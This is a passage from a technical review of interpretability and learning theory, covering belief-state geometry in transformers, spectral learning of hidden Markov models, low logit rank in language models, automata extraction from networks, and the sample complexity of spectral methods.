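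Balcells and colleagues describe this as approximately optimal Bayesian prediction, whereas *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* concludes that models use short windows instead of optimal inference. The two papers' measurements differ less than their conclusions do. For most of the HMMs, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. A short window can be enough to approximate a belief, and a probe can't easily distinguish the approximation from the exact belief.

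For most combinations of model and HMM, Balcells and colleagues also extracted predictions from the activations that were better than the model's own output. A spectral method that uses only outputs would miss this extra information.

### The challenge from untrained networks

*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, first posted in May 2026 and since revised with new experiments, is the main challenge to these results. It trained 15 two-layer transformers on an HMM with four hidden states and six symbols, using five random seeds at each of three levels of difficulty. The harder levels kept the same transitions between hidden states but made the states' output distributions overlap more. For example, the first state emitted its most likely symbol 78% of the time at the easiest level, 45% at the middle level and 24% at the hardest. Every transformer's loss was within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per token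 of the lowest possible.

At every level, a linear probe recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one. A probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better, so recent tokens were enough to recover the beliefs to this accuracy.

This doesn't overturn the Mess3 result, because Shai and colleagues saw the fractal improve during training, and its fine detail depends on a longer history. But it means that a high $R^2$ is weak evidence of learning without an untrained baseline. The objection applies less to the five-process experiment, because training reduced the activations there from about 100 dimensions to 11.

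The benchmark's main test measures whether a model's activations follow the transitions between hidden states, not only whether the belief can be read from them. It sorts activations into four groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and uses labelled data to match the groups to the hidden states. It then counts how often one group follows another in new sequences and compares the result with the true transition matrix. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching rows, which is zero for a perfect match.

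| States taken from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| SAE on the trained transformer | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Random assignment | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, the trained and untrained transformers both had errors far below the random baseline, and the gap between them was within the variation between seeds. Training clearly helped only in the medium case, where the benefit appeared in every seed. In the hard case, the method recovered nothing. A second transition matrix gave the same pattern of decline.

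The interventions also support the easy and medium results. Replacing an activation with a group's average should make the transformer predict the typical output of that group's hidden state. In the medium case, this reduced the error from 0.385 to 0.188, while using a wrong group's average gave an error of 0.394. In the hard case, the right and wrong groups gave almost the same result (0.0223 and 0.0228).

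However, the failure in the hard case is weak evidence about whether the transformers hold belief states. Even an ideal observer could identify the current hidden state only 38% of the time, so beliefs are rarely near certainty and may not form four groups. K-means forces a continuous quantity into four clusters. A spectral method wouldn't need to do this, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Running K-means on the exact beliefs would show how much of the error comes from the clustering.

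The evidence against SAEs is weak too. The benchmark included only one SAE, with 128 features and fixed settings, trained for two passes over roughly 19,000 activations, a tiny fraction of the usual amount. An SAE that small and briefly trained could easily fail for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

### Finding a state without knowing it in advance

Most of these studies calculate the beliefs first and then look for a linear map to them. This method can show that a state is present, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the model's hidden variables. Shai and colleagues say that finding the separate subspaces without supervision will require new tools. *Beliefs in feedback* calls discovery without known beliefs the pivotal next step and names sparse dictionary learning as a natural candidate.

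*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) took that step on a toy model before searching for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B. The toy model was a small transformer trained on a combination of three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes, again with a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Levinson trained SAEs on its activations, grouped decoder directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) to each group. Each of the five processes matched a different group. The groups predicted the true beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89, averaging 0.61. For the Mess3 processes, the method also found the right number of corners.

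This is the best evidence so far that an SAE can help find belief states, although single SAE features did not correspond to hidden states. They were active in different regions of the same triangle and described the belief only as a group. The scores are also for the best of many settings, which someone without the true beliefs couldn't pick in the same way.

Levinson reports that the principal components that separate the outputs of one process often separate those of another, and concludes that the processes share directions in the residual stream. This may not contradict the nearly perpendicular subspaces in the other five-process experiment, because principal component analysis can return arbitrary mixtures of two perpendicular subspaces when their variances are similar.

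The closest spectral work is *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which converts transformers into weighted automata by spectral learning on truncated Hankel matrices. No published study seems to have run spectral HMM learning and an SAE on the same toy activations.

The five-process transformer would suit such a comparison. Regressing future activations on past ones should find the roughly ten dimensions that carry the beliefs, but it cannot divide them into five pairs, because every recombination of the ten predicts equally well. Levinson's grouping of SAE features is meant to make this division. ICA might also make it, because beliefs about independent processes are independent.

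## Are the outputs of real language models low-rank?

The toy processes had only a few hidden states, so a small table of pasts and futures could reveal them. For a pretrained language model, spectral methods are practical only if the state that links past to future also has a modest number of dimensions. Researchers can test this using only the model's outputs, by tabulating them and counting the independent patterns.

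The Hankel matrix of a real language model's output probabilities is not low-rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that a modern model produces essentially disjoint sets of continuations for different sampled prompts. Each row of the matrix is then close to zero wherever the other rows are not, so no row is a weighted sum of the others, and the rank grows with the number of prompts. An HMM of manageable size can't imitate such a model. The matrix of log probabilities seems more likely to be low-rank.

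### The extended logit matrix

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, builds a table with a row for each past $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a next token $z$. Each entry is the score, or logit, of $z$ after the model has read $h$ followed by $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(h, (f, z)) = \log \Pr(z \mid h f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z' \in \Sigma} \log \Pr(z' \mid h f),$$

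where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. The second term subtracts the average log-probability over all tokens. If the futures include every sequence up to some length, a single row contains everything one needs to continue $h$ token by token up to that length.

An entry of an HMM's Hankel matrix is the probability of a whole sequence, whereas an entry of the logit table is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. This can change the rank greatly. For example, a process might emit ten random bits and then repeat them, copying each correctly with probability 0.99. There are 1,024 possible pasts after the first ten bits, and the table of continuation probabilities has rank 1,024 because each past makes a different continuation most likely. In the logit table, the score for a 1 at the $i$-th repeated position is 2.30 if bit $i$ was a 1 and −2.30 if it was a 0, whatever the other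 bits were. Ten numbers determine each row, and the rank is ten.

The same applies to any independent processes that run side by side. Their probabilities multiply, so the Hankel rank of the combined process is the product of their Hankel ranks, as in the five-process experiment. The combined logit rank is at most the sum of their logit ranks, because log-probabilities add.

Taking logarithms can also raise the rank. The two-state HMM used earlier has a Hankel matrix of rank two, but its logit matrix has infinite rank because logarithms don't distribute over weighted sums. Low logit rank neither implies nor follows from the assumption behind spectral learning of HMMs.

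A language model's output layer multiplies the final activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, by a fixed matrix, so a table of scores with one row per complete context and one column per next token has rank at most $d$. The extended matrix has no such guarantee, because it splits each context into a past $h$, which belongs to the row, and a future $f$, which belongs to the column. For example, if $d = 1$, a single number $c(hf)$ sets all the scores after the context $hf$. If that number is 1 when $f$ repeats $h$ and 0 otherwise, the extended matrix contains an identity matrix, and its rank is at least the number of pasts. So if trained models have a low-rank extended matrix, the output layer alone can't be the reason.

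### A power law just above the threshold

The measurements used up to 10,000 pasts and 10,000 futures. In the main experiments, these were Wikipedia snippets, with pasts of 50 to 200 characters and futures of up to 150 characters. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have $10^{13}$ entries, so the researchers kept only 50 next tokens for each future.

For OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, the singular values after the largest fell roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-0.536}$. The squared error of the best rank-$r$ approximation is the sum of the remaining $\sigma_i^2$, so the threshold exponent is 1/2. If the exponent is larger, the sum converges even for an infinite table, so for any desired accuracy, some fixed rank is enough however large the table gets, whereas with a smaller exponent the rank has to grow in proportion to the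 table.

Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 1/2, including Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374. If the fitted power laws held exactly at the measured size, then excluding the largest singular value, 500 directions would capture about 76% of the squared size of OLMo-7b's table but only about 42% of the untrained model's. This separates trained from untrained models more clearly than linear probes of transformers did in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, where the two were hard to tell apart.

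Low-rank tables can also be converted back into next-token probabilities and compared with the model's own. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell roughly as a power law as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and tables with up to 16 times fewer entries gave similar curves. During the training of OLMo-1b, this divergence dropped sharply early on and then slowly rose again. A model therefore learns low-rank structure early, and later training seems to add structure that a low-rank table captures less well.

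Extending these results from 10,000 pasts to all possible text is risky because 0.536 is close to 0.5. In an infinite table with that exponent, 500 directions would capture only 39% of the squared size, and capturing 90% would take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ directions. The required rank would be constant but far too large to use. The fitted exponent also tends to decrease slightly as the table grows, according to the paper's appendix.

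The choice of next tokens is another weakness. The 50 tokens were the most likely ones after the future alone, without the past. If the past introduces a character's name and the future doesn't mention it, that name will often be missing from the table, even though the past matters most for tokens like this. The results were similar with 200 tokens and with 50 chosen at random, but a random choice from 100,000 tokens would rarely include the name either. The pasts were also too short to show how the rank behaves over a long document.

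### Relations between prompts

In a table of low rank, the rows for some pasts are nearly weighted sums of the rows for others. These relations might hold only for the chosen futures, so the researchers tested them on nonsense futures made by shuffling tokens among the original ones. For OLMo-1b, the relations largely still held. They also carried over from one model to another, except to or from the untrained model.

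Generated text gives further evidence of shared structure. The researchers wrote a target passage's row as a weighted sum of rows for nonsensical prompts, then used the same weights to combine OLMo-1b's scores for those prompts and generate text. The result stayed closer to OLMo-1b's predictions for the target than several baselines did, including OLMo-1b restricted to the last five tokens. Finding the weights required the model's scores for the target passage. In a version with ordinary prompts, weights fitted only to the next token worked well for the first new token but much worse afterwards, so the shared structure extends beyond what the output layer imposes.

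Pasts with similar rows often have similar subjects. A passage about a Nigerian airstrip was closest to one about a Canadian air base that became a municipal airport, and a passage about a German U-boat was closest to one about a German floatplane. But a passage about airline deregulation was closest to one about Green parties.

The agreement between models suggests that these relations come from the text the models learned to predict. It is weaker evidence about the models' internal mechanisms, because Mamba shares much of the structure despite having no attention layers.

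### Input-switched affine networks

A model with exactly low logit rank is equivalent to a simple recurrent network. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduced this architecture to make recurrent networks easier to interpret. The current token $z_t$ selects a matrix and a vector, which update the hidden state without any nonlinearity:

$$x_t = A_{z_t} x_{t-1} + b_{z_t}.$$

The softmax of $B x_t$ gives the next-token probabilities by exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one. The vector $b$ is unnecessary if the state has an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

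This closely resembles Jaeger's observable operator models, which also have one matrix per symbol. In Jaeger's models, however, a linear function of the state must equal a probability, which severely restricts the matrices. Here the matrices can be arbitrary, because the softmax turns any scores into valid probabilities.

The equivalence theorem in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* applies to sequences of a fixed length $T$. The extended logit matrix has rank at most $d$ for every split of a sequence into past and future if and only if an input-switched affine network with $d$ state dimensions gives the same probabilities as the language model. The network's matrices may differ between positions.

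The network's scores after any future are a linear function of the $d$ numbers in its state, so the table's rank is at most $d$. Conversely, if the table has rank at most $d$, we can choose $d$ pasts of each length whose rows span all the others. The state is then the weights that express the current row in terms of those rows. When a token $z$ arrives, the new row consists of the columns of the old row whose futures begin with $z$, so the same weights express it in terms of the rows for the old basis pasts, each extended by $z$. Rewriting those rows in terms of the next basis is a linear step, which gives the matrix for $z$ at that position.

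Position-dependent matrices are a drawback for anyone who wants one set of rules for every position. A network can always use fixed matrices instead if each position gets its own block of the state and the contents are passed along, but this takes $Td$ dimensions, or 100,000 for $d = 100$ and $T = 1{,}000$ tokens. The measurements are more encouraging than this worst case, since the singular values fell as described even though each table mixed pasts of many lengths.

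The state's coordinates are as ambiguous as in the predictive method. In the repeated-bits example, the ten numbers could be the bits themselves or any ten independent mixtures of them.

*Rational Recurrences* (2018) proves that a weighted automaton can compute each coordinate of these networks' state. The extended logit matrix can also be seen as the Hankel matrix of the function that maps a sequence to the score of its last token. Fliess's theorem applies to that function, though not to the model's probabilities.

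### Learning from logit queries

A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from samples. Suppose the last bit of a sequence usually equals the parity of a secret subset of the earlier bits. The logit rank is low because the score of the last bit depends only on a single sign, which flips at each 1 in a secret position. But researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from noisy samples.

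Golowich and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose its own inputs. It can submit any sequence and receive a score for every possible next token, which some commercial interfaces also provide. It can also sample text from the model.

For each position, the algorithm keeps lists of basis pasts and test futures. It expresses the row for a new text as a weighted sum of the basis rows, using only the test futures, and then checks whether the sum also holds on other continuations. If the check fails on a continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the test futures and starts again. Because the space is $d$-dimensional, the check can fail only about $d$ times at each position, up to logarithmic factors, so the process ends. Small errors could grow exponentially along a sequence if the weights grew, so the algorithm solves for the weights at all earlier positions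 together and keeps them between −2 and 2.

The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a learned distribution over sequences of $T$ tokens within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. (No event's probability then differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two.) Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most about

$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, |\Sigma|^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

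This bound is polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient in theory. For 20 tokens, rank 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $10^{49}$. It may be very loose, though, since a simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 imitation of TinyStories-8M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. The imitation's output was readable but clumsy.

The accuracy requirement is a more serious problem. The theorem allows a model to be only approximately low-rank, but the average error of the rank-$d$ approximation must be below about $d^{-9.5}$, or $10^{-19}$ at rank 100, even before accounting for the sequence length and vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 pasts and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, and found that it falls roughly as $d^{-0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank from 1 to 100 would reduce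 the error by only 37%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank.

They describe the result as the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a class of models that plausibly captures modern language models. The general form of the assumption is plausible, but the exponents are so far apart that the guarantee doesn't cover any model they measured. They acknowledge this and list closing the gap as an open problem.

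The algorithm is also less useful for interpretability than one might expect from the equivalence theorem. It outputs a collection of pasts, futures and scores, and a procedure that solves an optimisation problem to produce each token. This need not be an input-switched affine network, so a researcher would still have to turn it into a compact state with update rules.

### Is there a true number of latent states?

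When an HMM meets the rank conditions, the number of non-zero singular values equals the number of hidden states. Singular values that follow a power law have no such cut-off. With an exponent of 0.536, doubling the index lowers the singular value by 31%, whether from the 5th to the 10th or from the 500th to the 1,000th. The number of dimensions to keep, for example 300 or 400, therefore depends on how much accuracy one needs.

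The directions are also hard to separate. Neighbouring singular values around the 100th differ by about 0.5%, so a slightly different sample of text could easily mix their directions. Most of the individual axes are probably unstable, even if the subspace as a whole is stable.

A smooth decline in the spectrum does not show that language models lack latent variables. A few variables, such as the language and topic of a passage, presumably matter almost everywhere, while many others matter only in particular contexts. This mixture could plausibly produce such a spectrum. The argument against a true number of states is only an argument against inferring that number from the spectrum. Counting latent variables requires a further assumption, such as sparsity or independence, to divide the space.

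As with a Hankel matrix, a good approximation of the outputs doesn't show which variables a network computes or where it stores them. To test whether the network uses the same summary of the past as the affine network, one could fit a map from the residual stream to the affine network's state, change the activation along one of that state's directions, and check whether the scores for later tokens change as the affine network predicts. Neither paper attempts this, but *Sequences of Logits* suggests looking for concepts in the space of pasts as an approach to interpretability that doesn't depend on the architecture.

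### Weighted automata extracted from networks

Researchers were replacing neural networks with automata well before they measured logit rank. Much of this work builds on L\*, a classical algorithm that learns a finite automaton by checking whether the target accepts particular strings and whether a proposed automaton matches the target exactly. If the target is a neural network, only the first check is possible.

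Weiss and colleagues worked around this for recurrent networks in 2018. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) explains that their method divides the network's continuous state space into regions and compares the proposed automaton with the coarse automaton those regions define. If the two disagree, either the proposed automaton needs correcting or the regions are too coarse. Okudono and colleagues extended extraction to weighted automata in 2019, using regression on the network's states, and by 2021 researchers were applying spectral algorithms to language models.

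Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no state that changes with each token. Zhang and colleagues work with transformers that classify whole strings, and treat the final vector at a marker before the string as the state. They acknowledge that the transitions between these states are simulated, because the transformer processes all the tokens at once instead of moving from one state to the next.

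*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* tries to derive a real recurrence from the attention formula. It considers a single attention layer without an MLP or position information. At position $n$, the layer outputs an average of value vectors $v_i$, with weights that depend on how well a query vector $q_n$ matches each key vector $k_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{q_n^\top k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{q_n^\top k_i}}.$$

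A recurrent network can compute this weighted average by reading the tokens in order and storing the logarithm of the total weight and the weighted average so far. This takes $d+1$ numbers for vectors of length $d$. As printed, the construction divides by the total weight again at the end, which must be a mistake. For example, two tokens with weight 1 each and values 2 and 4 have an average of 3, but the extra division gives 1.5.

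A more serious problem is that the recurrence works only for a fixed query. The query comes from the latest token, so it usually changes when a new token arrives. The network then has to start again from the first token, because the old average used weights for the old query. The theorem therefore gives a separate computation for each position, which is weaker than the single recurrent network that the paper's claim of equivalence suggests.

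One could repair the construction for this simplified layer by having a recurrent network keep a separate average for every token in the vocabulary and read out the one for the current token. This works because, without position information, the query depends only on the current token. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 768, the state would contain about 38 million numbers. The repair fails in a deeper transformer because queries in later layers depend on the whole preceding text.

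The second step applies spectral learning to the recurrent network's outputs, using a Hankel matrix with a row and a column for every string of up to $\theta$ symbols. With two symbols and $\theta = 10$, there are 2,047 strings, so the matrix has about four million entries. With 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 2$, there are 2.5 billion strings and more than $10^{18}$ entries. According to the paper, this exponential growth prevented tests of the method on real transformers. Sampling pasts and futures, as in the logit experiments, would make the matrix manageable, but the guarantee assumes that the matrix includes every string.

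Exact recovery also requires the Hankel matrix to have finite rank, and even a very simple attention layer can violate this. Suppose the layer gives every token equal weight, with value 1 for the letter a and 0 for the letter b, so that it outputs the share of a's in the string. If row $i$ is the past with one a followed by $i-1$ b's, and column $j$ is the future with $j-1$ b's, the entry is $1/(i+j-1)$. These entries form the Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank and no finite weighted automaton can compute the share exactly.

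Its singular values nevertheless fall very fast, starting at 1.75, 0.343, 0.036 and 0.0025, so three is a sensible working number of states even though the exact number is infinite. Three dimensions reproduce every entry of this ten-by-ten table to within 0.0025. The logit spectra of trained language models have no such obvious cutoff.

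## How much data spectral methods need, and what noise does to them

The worked examples so far used exact probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated from data, small singular values amplify the estimation errors because spectral learning divides by them. If the smallest singular value of the pair matrix is 0.072 but is estimated as 0.062, its reciprocal rises from 13.9 to 16.1. The same error in the larger singular value, 0.542, raises the reciprocal only from 1.85 to 1.88. Sampling error therefore has the largest effect in the direction that reveals the second hidden state.

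### The bound of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang

The main guarantee covers the total error over all sequences of $t$ symbols, which is the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated probabilities. In the final version of the theorem, published in 2012, Hsu et al. prove that this total is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the number $N$ of independent triples satisfies

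$$N \;\ge\; C\,\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_m(O)^2\,\sigma_m(P_{2,1})^4} + \frac{m\; n_0(\varepsilon_0)}{\sigma_m(O)^2\,\sigma_m(P_{2,1})^2}\right)\log\frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \frac{\sigma_m(O)\,\sigma_m(P_{2,1})\,\varepsilon}{4t\sqrt m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden states, $\sigma_m$ is the $m$-th largest singular value of a matrix, and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

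The fourth power comes from the division. An error of size $e$ in the pair matrix changes its pseudoinverse by up to about $e/\sigma_m(P_{2,1})^2$. Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, keeping the result accurate requires $N$ to grow as $1/\sigma_m(P_{2,1})^4$. The factor $\sigma_m(O)$ measures how well the symbols distinguish the hidden states. The factor $t^2/\varepsilon^2$ arises because predicting a sequence means multiplying $t$ estimated matrices. Hsu and colleagues show that the errors in these matrices add up roughly linearly instead of growing exponentially.

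The second term reflects the size of the vocabulary, because the algorithm estimates a separate triple matrix for each middle symbol. Here $n_0(\varepsilon_0)$ is the number of symbols needed to cover all but a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the probability. If the $k$-th most common symbol has a frequency proportional to $1/k^s$ with $s > 1$, then $n_0(\varepsilon_0)$ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on vocabulary size. But this bound grows as $\varepsilon_0^{-1/(s-1)}$, which for $s = 1.1$ is the tenth power of $1/\varepsilon_0$. Word frequencies have $s$ close to 1, so in practice $n_0(\varepsilon_0)$ is limited only by the size of the vocabulary.

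In the two-state example, $\sigma_2(P_{2,1})$ is 0.072, and its inverse fourth power is about 38,000. With $\sigma_2(O) = 0.497$, the bracketed expression is about 308,000. For ten symbols and a total error of 0.1, the bound is about 3 billion triples before multiplying by the constant and the logarithm.

That is very pessimistic. There are only 1,024 sequences of ten symbols, and counting them would reach the same accuracy with about 100,000 samples. But the number of samples needed for counting doubles with every extra symbol, while the bound grows only as $t^2$. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound is smaller from 28 symbols onwards.

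A second theorem of Hsu and colleagues shows that the error in next-symbol predictions does not grow with the length of the past, because each new symbol helps correct the estimated state. This theorem needs more data than the first, and it assumes that every hidden state can emit every symbol and then move to any state. The process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit violates this assumption.

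### When two hidden states look alike

In the example, the two states emit c with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows how the bound changes as these probabilities approach each other while the transitions stay the same. The last column gives a threshold from *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021).

| Probability of c in each state | $\sigma_2(P_{2,1})$ | $\sigma_2(P_{2,1})^{-4}$ | Bracket in the bound | Threshold for learning the parameters |
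|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.072 | 38,000 | 310,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.675 and 0.425 | 0.019 | 8 million | 260 million | 210,000 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.003 | 11 billion | 2.3 trillion | 52 million |

The smallest pair singular value shrinks roughly as the square of the gap between the two emission probabilities, because the gap limits how much the hidden state affects each of the two symbols in a pair. Its inverse fourth power therefore scales as the inverse eighth power of the gap, and $\sigma_m(O)$ contributes two more inverse powers. Halving the gap multiplies the bound by up to about 1,000.

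Some of this growth is unavoidable. For HMMs with two states, Abraham and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, up to constants. Learning the parameters becomes possible once the length $n$ of the observed sequence is large compared with

$$\frac{1}{s^2\, r^4\, d^6},$$

where $s$ is the smaller probability of switching state, $r$ is the absolute value of the second eigenvalue of $T$, and $d$ is the distance between the two emission distributions. Halving the distance multiplies this threshold by 64. No method can avoid that, since the lower bound applies to every estimator.

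Their own estimator uses only the frequencies of triples of consecutive symbols. Triples therefore contain enough information to learn two-state HMMs at the best possible rate. However, the estimator searches for the best-fitting parameters instead of using a singular value decomposition.

A model can predict well without identifying every state of the process. In the last row of the table, the probability of each pair differs by only 0.0016 from what independent symbols would give, so a model with a single state already predicts pairs almost perfectly. Finding the second state takes an enormous amount of data and hardly improves prediction. Researchers can ignore that state if they only want a good predictor, but not if they want to know what variables the process has.

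### Taking the vocabulary out of the bound

In *Spectral dimensionality reduction for HMMs*, Foster, Rodu and Ungar (2012) project the middle symbol of each triple down to $m$ dimensions as well. This replaces the separate matrix for each symbol with a single $m \times m \times m$ tensor. For 100 hidden states and 50,000 tokens, the number of entries falls from 500 million to one million. Their bound is

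$$N \;\ge\; \frac{128\,m^2}{\left((1+\varepsilon)^{1/(2t+3)} - 1\right)^2 \Lambda^2\, \sigma_m^4}\,\log\frac{2m}{\eta},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the smallest singular value of the projected pair matrix. $\Lambda$ is the smallest absolute value of any entry in the projected averages, in the inverse of the projected pair matrix, or in the tensor. The vocabulary size appears nowhere. The guarantee is also stronger, because the estimate for every single sequence is within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the truth. A researcher can check a version of the conditions using only estimated quantities.

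However, the theorem assumes that the projection $U$ is already known, so its bound doesn't cover the whole procedure. Foster and colleagues say that estimating $U$ reduces accuracy by as much as in the earlier analysis. The bound also still contains the inverse fourth power of the singular value.

The new factor $\Lambda$ can be very small. On word sequences from the web, Foster and colleagues found that $\Lambda$ fell roughly as $m^{-6}$ and $\sigma_m$ as $m^{-3.2}$. If both trends hold, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about 100 million. They regard $\Lambda$ as mostly an artefact because rotating or rescaling $U$ changes it. They propose estimating likelihood ratios to make it larger.

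This bound has an explicit constant, so we can evaluate it for the two-state example with $U$ as the identity. For sequences of ten symbols, it requires about $10^{15}$ triples to reach 10% accuracy with 95% confidence. Counting the sequences directly would achieve the same accuracy and confidence with roughly ten million samples. Both bounds are more useful for identifying which HMMs are hard to learn than for deciding how much data to collect.

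### Noisy parity

For some HMMs, ample data doesn't help. The standard example is the parity problem mentioned earlier, in which a label follows $n$ random bits and usually shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s.

If the subset has 20 bits, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given any 19 of them. Averages over a few symbols therefore contain no information about the subset, as Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*. A number of samples roughly proportional to $n$ is enough to determine the subset in principle, but the obvious way to find it is to try all $2^n$ subsets. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) describes a 2003 algorithm that takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and samples. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists,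 and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still uses this as an assumption.

Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, generate these sequences using an HMM with four hidden states and transitions that depend on the position. The four states can record the current bit and the running parity of the secret bits so far. The next bit is random, so the current bit has no influence on what follows. Each transition matrix therefore has two pairs of identical columns and has rank two instead of four.

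The condition that $T$ has full rank rules this out. With fixed transition rules, the hidden state must also record the position, which takes about $4n$ states. The emission matrix then also lacks full rank, because with two symbols its rank is at most two. Mossel and Roch show that HMMs are efficiently learnable if the determinants of these matrices are not too close to zero. If noisy parity is hard, that condition is close to the weakest possible.

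The difficulty disappears when a researcher can choose the inputs. To test whether bit 7 is in the secret subset, the researcher can set bit 7 to 1 and all the others to 0, then check the probability that the label is 1. One query per bit is enough. More generally, Kakade and colleagues prove that a learner with access to exact conditional probabilities can learn any low-rank distribution over binary sequences in polynomial time. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) proves that every low-rank distribution can be learned efficiently even when the learner can only sample continuations of pasts it chooses.

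This helps anyone studying a network, because they can query it on any input. But the output probabilities of real language models are not low-rank, so these theorems don't cover them directly.

### A comparison with dictionary learning

Song and colleagues defend SAEs with a uniqueness theorem for which about $10^{194}$ examples are sufficient when there are 4,096 directions, with 40 active. Hsu and colleagues' bound is polynomial in the number of hidden states, which looks like a decisive advantage.

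The bound is still a steep polynomial in the number of states. The entries of the pair matrix are non-negative and sum to one, so its singular values sum to at most one. With $m$ states, the smallest is therefore at most $1/m$, and the bracketed term in the bound is at least $m^5$. For 4,096 states that is about $10^{18}$, even for an ideal HMM. SAEs are trained on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens, so neither guarantee applies at that scale.

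The two counts also measure different things. A dictionary with 40 of 4,096 directions active can describe more than 10^96 combinations, and an ordinary HMM would need a separate state for each. The dictionary theorem assumes exact reconstruction, so it has no noise term, whereas the spectral bound deals only with sampling noise.

### Which errors average out

Sampling error shrinks as the data grow. It largely disappears when a researcher reads the network's probabilities directly, but rounding errors remain, and the inversion magnifies them in the same way. Methods that use activations still have sampling error, because their averages depend on which texts the researcher ran through the network. Dhor and Chen's spectra, for example, converged on two of three models more slowly than their theory predicts.

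A trained network adds no random noise of its own, so noise in its activations means variation unrelated to the variable of interest. Suppose a measurement is a signal plus noise, where the signal has variance 1 and keeps 0.7 of its value at each step on average. The noise has variance 3 and is independent from one step to the next. The measurement has variance 4, most of it from noise. But the average product of successive measurements is 0.7, the same as without noise, because the noise at one step is unrelated to anything at the next.

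To benefit from this, the method must avoid same-time averages. Regressing each measurement on the one before gives a coefficient of $0.7/4 = 0.175$, which badly understates how long the signal lasts. Dividing the average product at a distance of two steps by the average at one step gives the correct value, $0.49/0.7 = 0.7$. Spectral methods do the same when they compare a shifted future with the original one. The noise still makes the averages harder to estimate. If the signal is also Gaussian and the pairs are independent samples, the one-step average needs about 11 times as much data for the same accuracy as it would without noise.

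Activations can easily violate the assumption that noise is independent across time. Attention lets neighbouring positions draw on the same earlier tokens, so an irrelevant detail, such as the spelling of a name in the first sentence, can affect the activations at hundreds of later positions. Its effect then remains in the lagged averages and looks like part of the state. A longer gap between past and future removes the effect only if the effect fades faster than the variable of interest.

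Gaussian noise also drops out of cumulants above the second, whether or not it is independent across time. Cumulants are combinations of moments, defined so that the cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants. For a variable with mean zero, the third cumulant is the average cube, and the fourth is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second are zero. An on/off feature that is active 1% of the time, scaled to variance one, has a fourth cumulant of about 95. Adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 3 quadruples the variance but leaves the fourth cumulant at about 95.

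ICA doesn't get the full benefit because it first whitens the data using the covariance, which contains the noise. After whitening, the true directions are generally not perpendicular, but ICA returns perpendicular ones. Whitening with lagged averages, or subtracting the noise covariance if it is known, avoids this problem.

Estimating fourth moments also takes a lot of data when features are rare. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens appears about 100 times in 10,000 tokens, so the estimate of its fourth moment has an error of around 10% even without noise.

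### Small singular values can matter a great deal

More data doesn't correct a model with too few dimensions. *Low-Rank Spectral Learning* (Kulesza, Rao and Singh, 2014) shows that dropping the smallest singular values can be disastrous even when the probabilities are known exactly. Researchers often drop these values on the assumption that they matter least.

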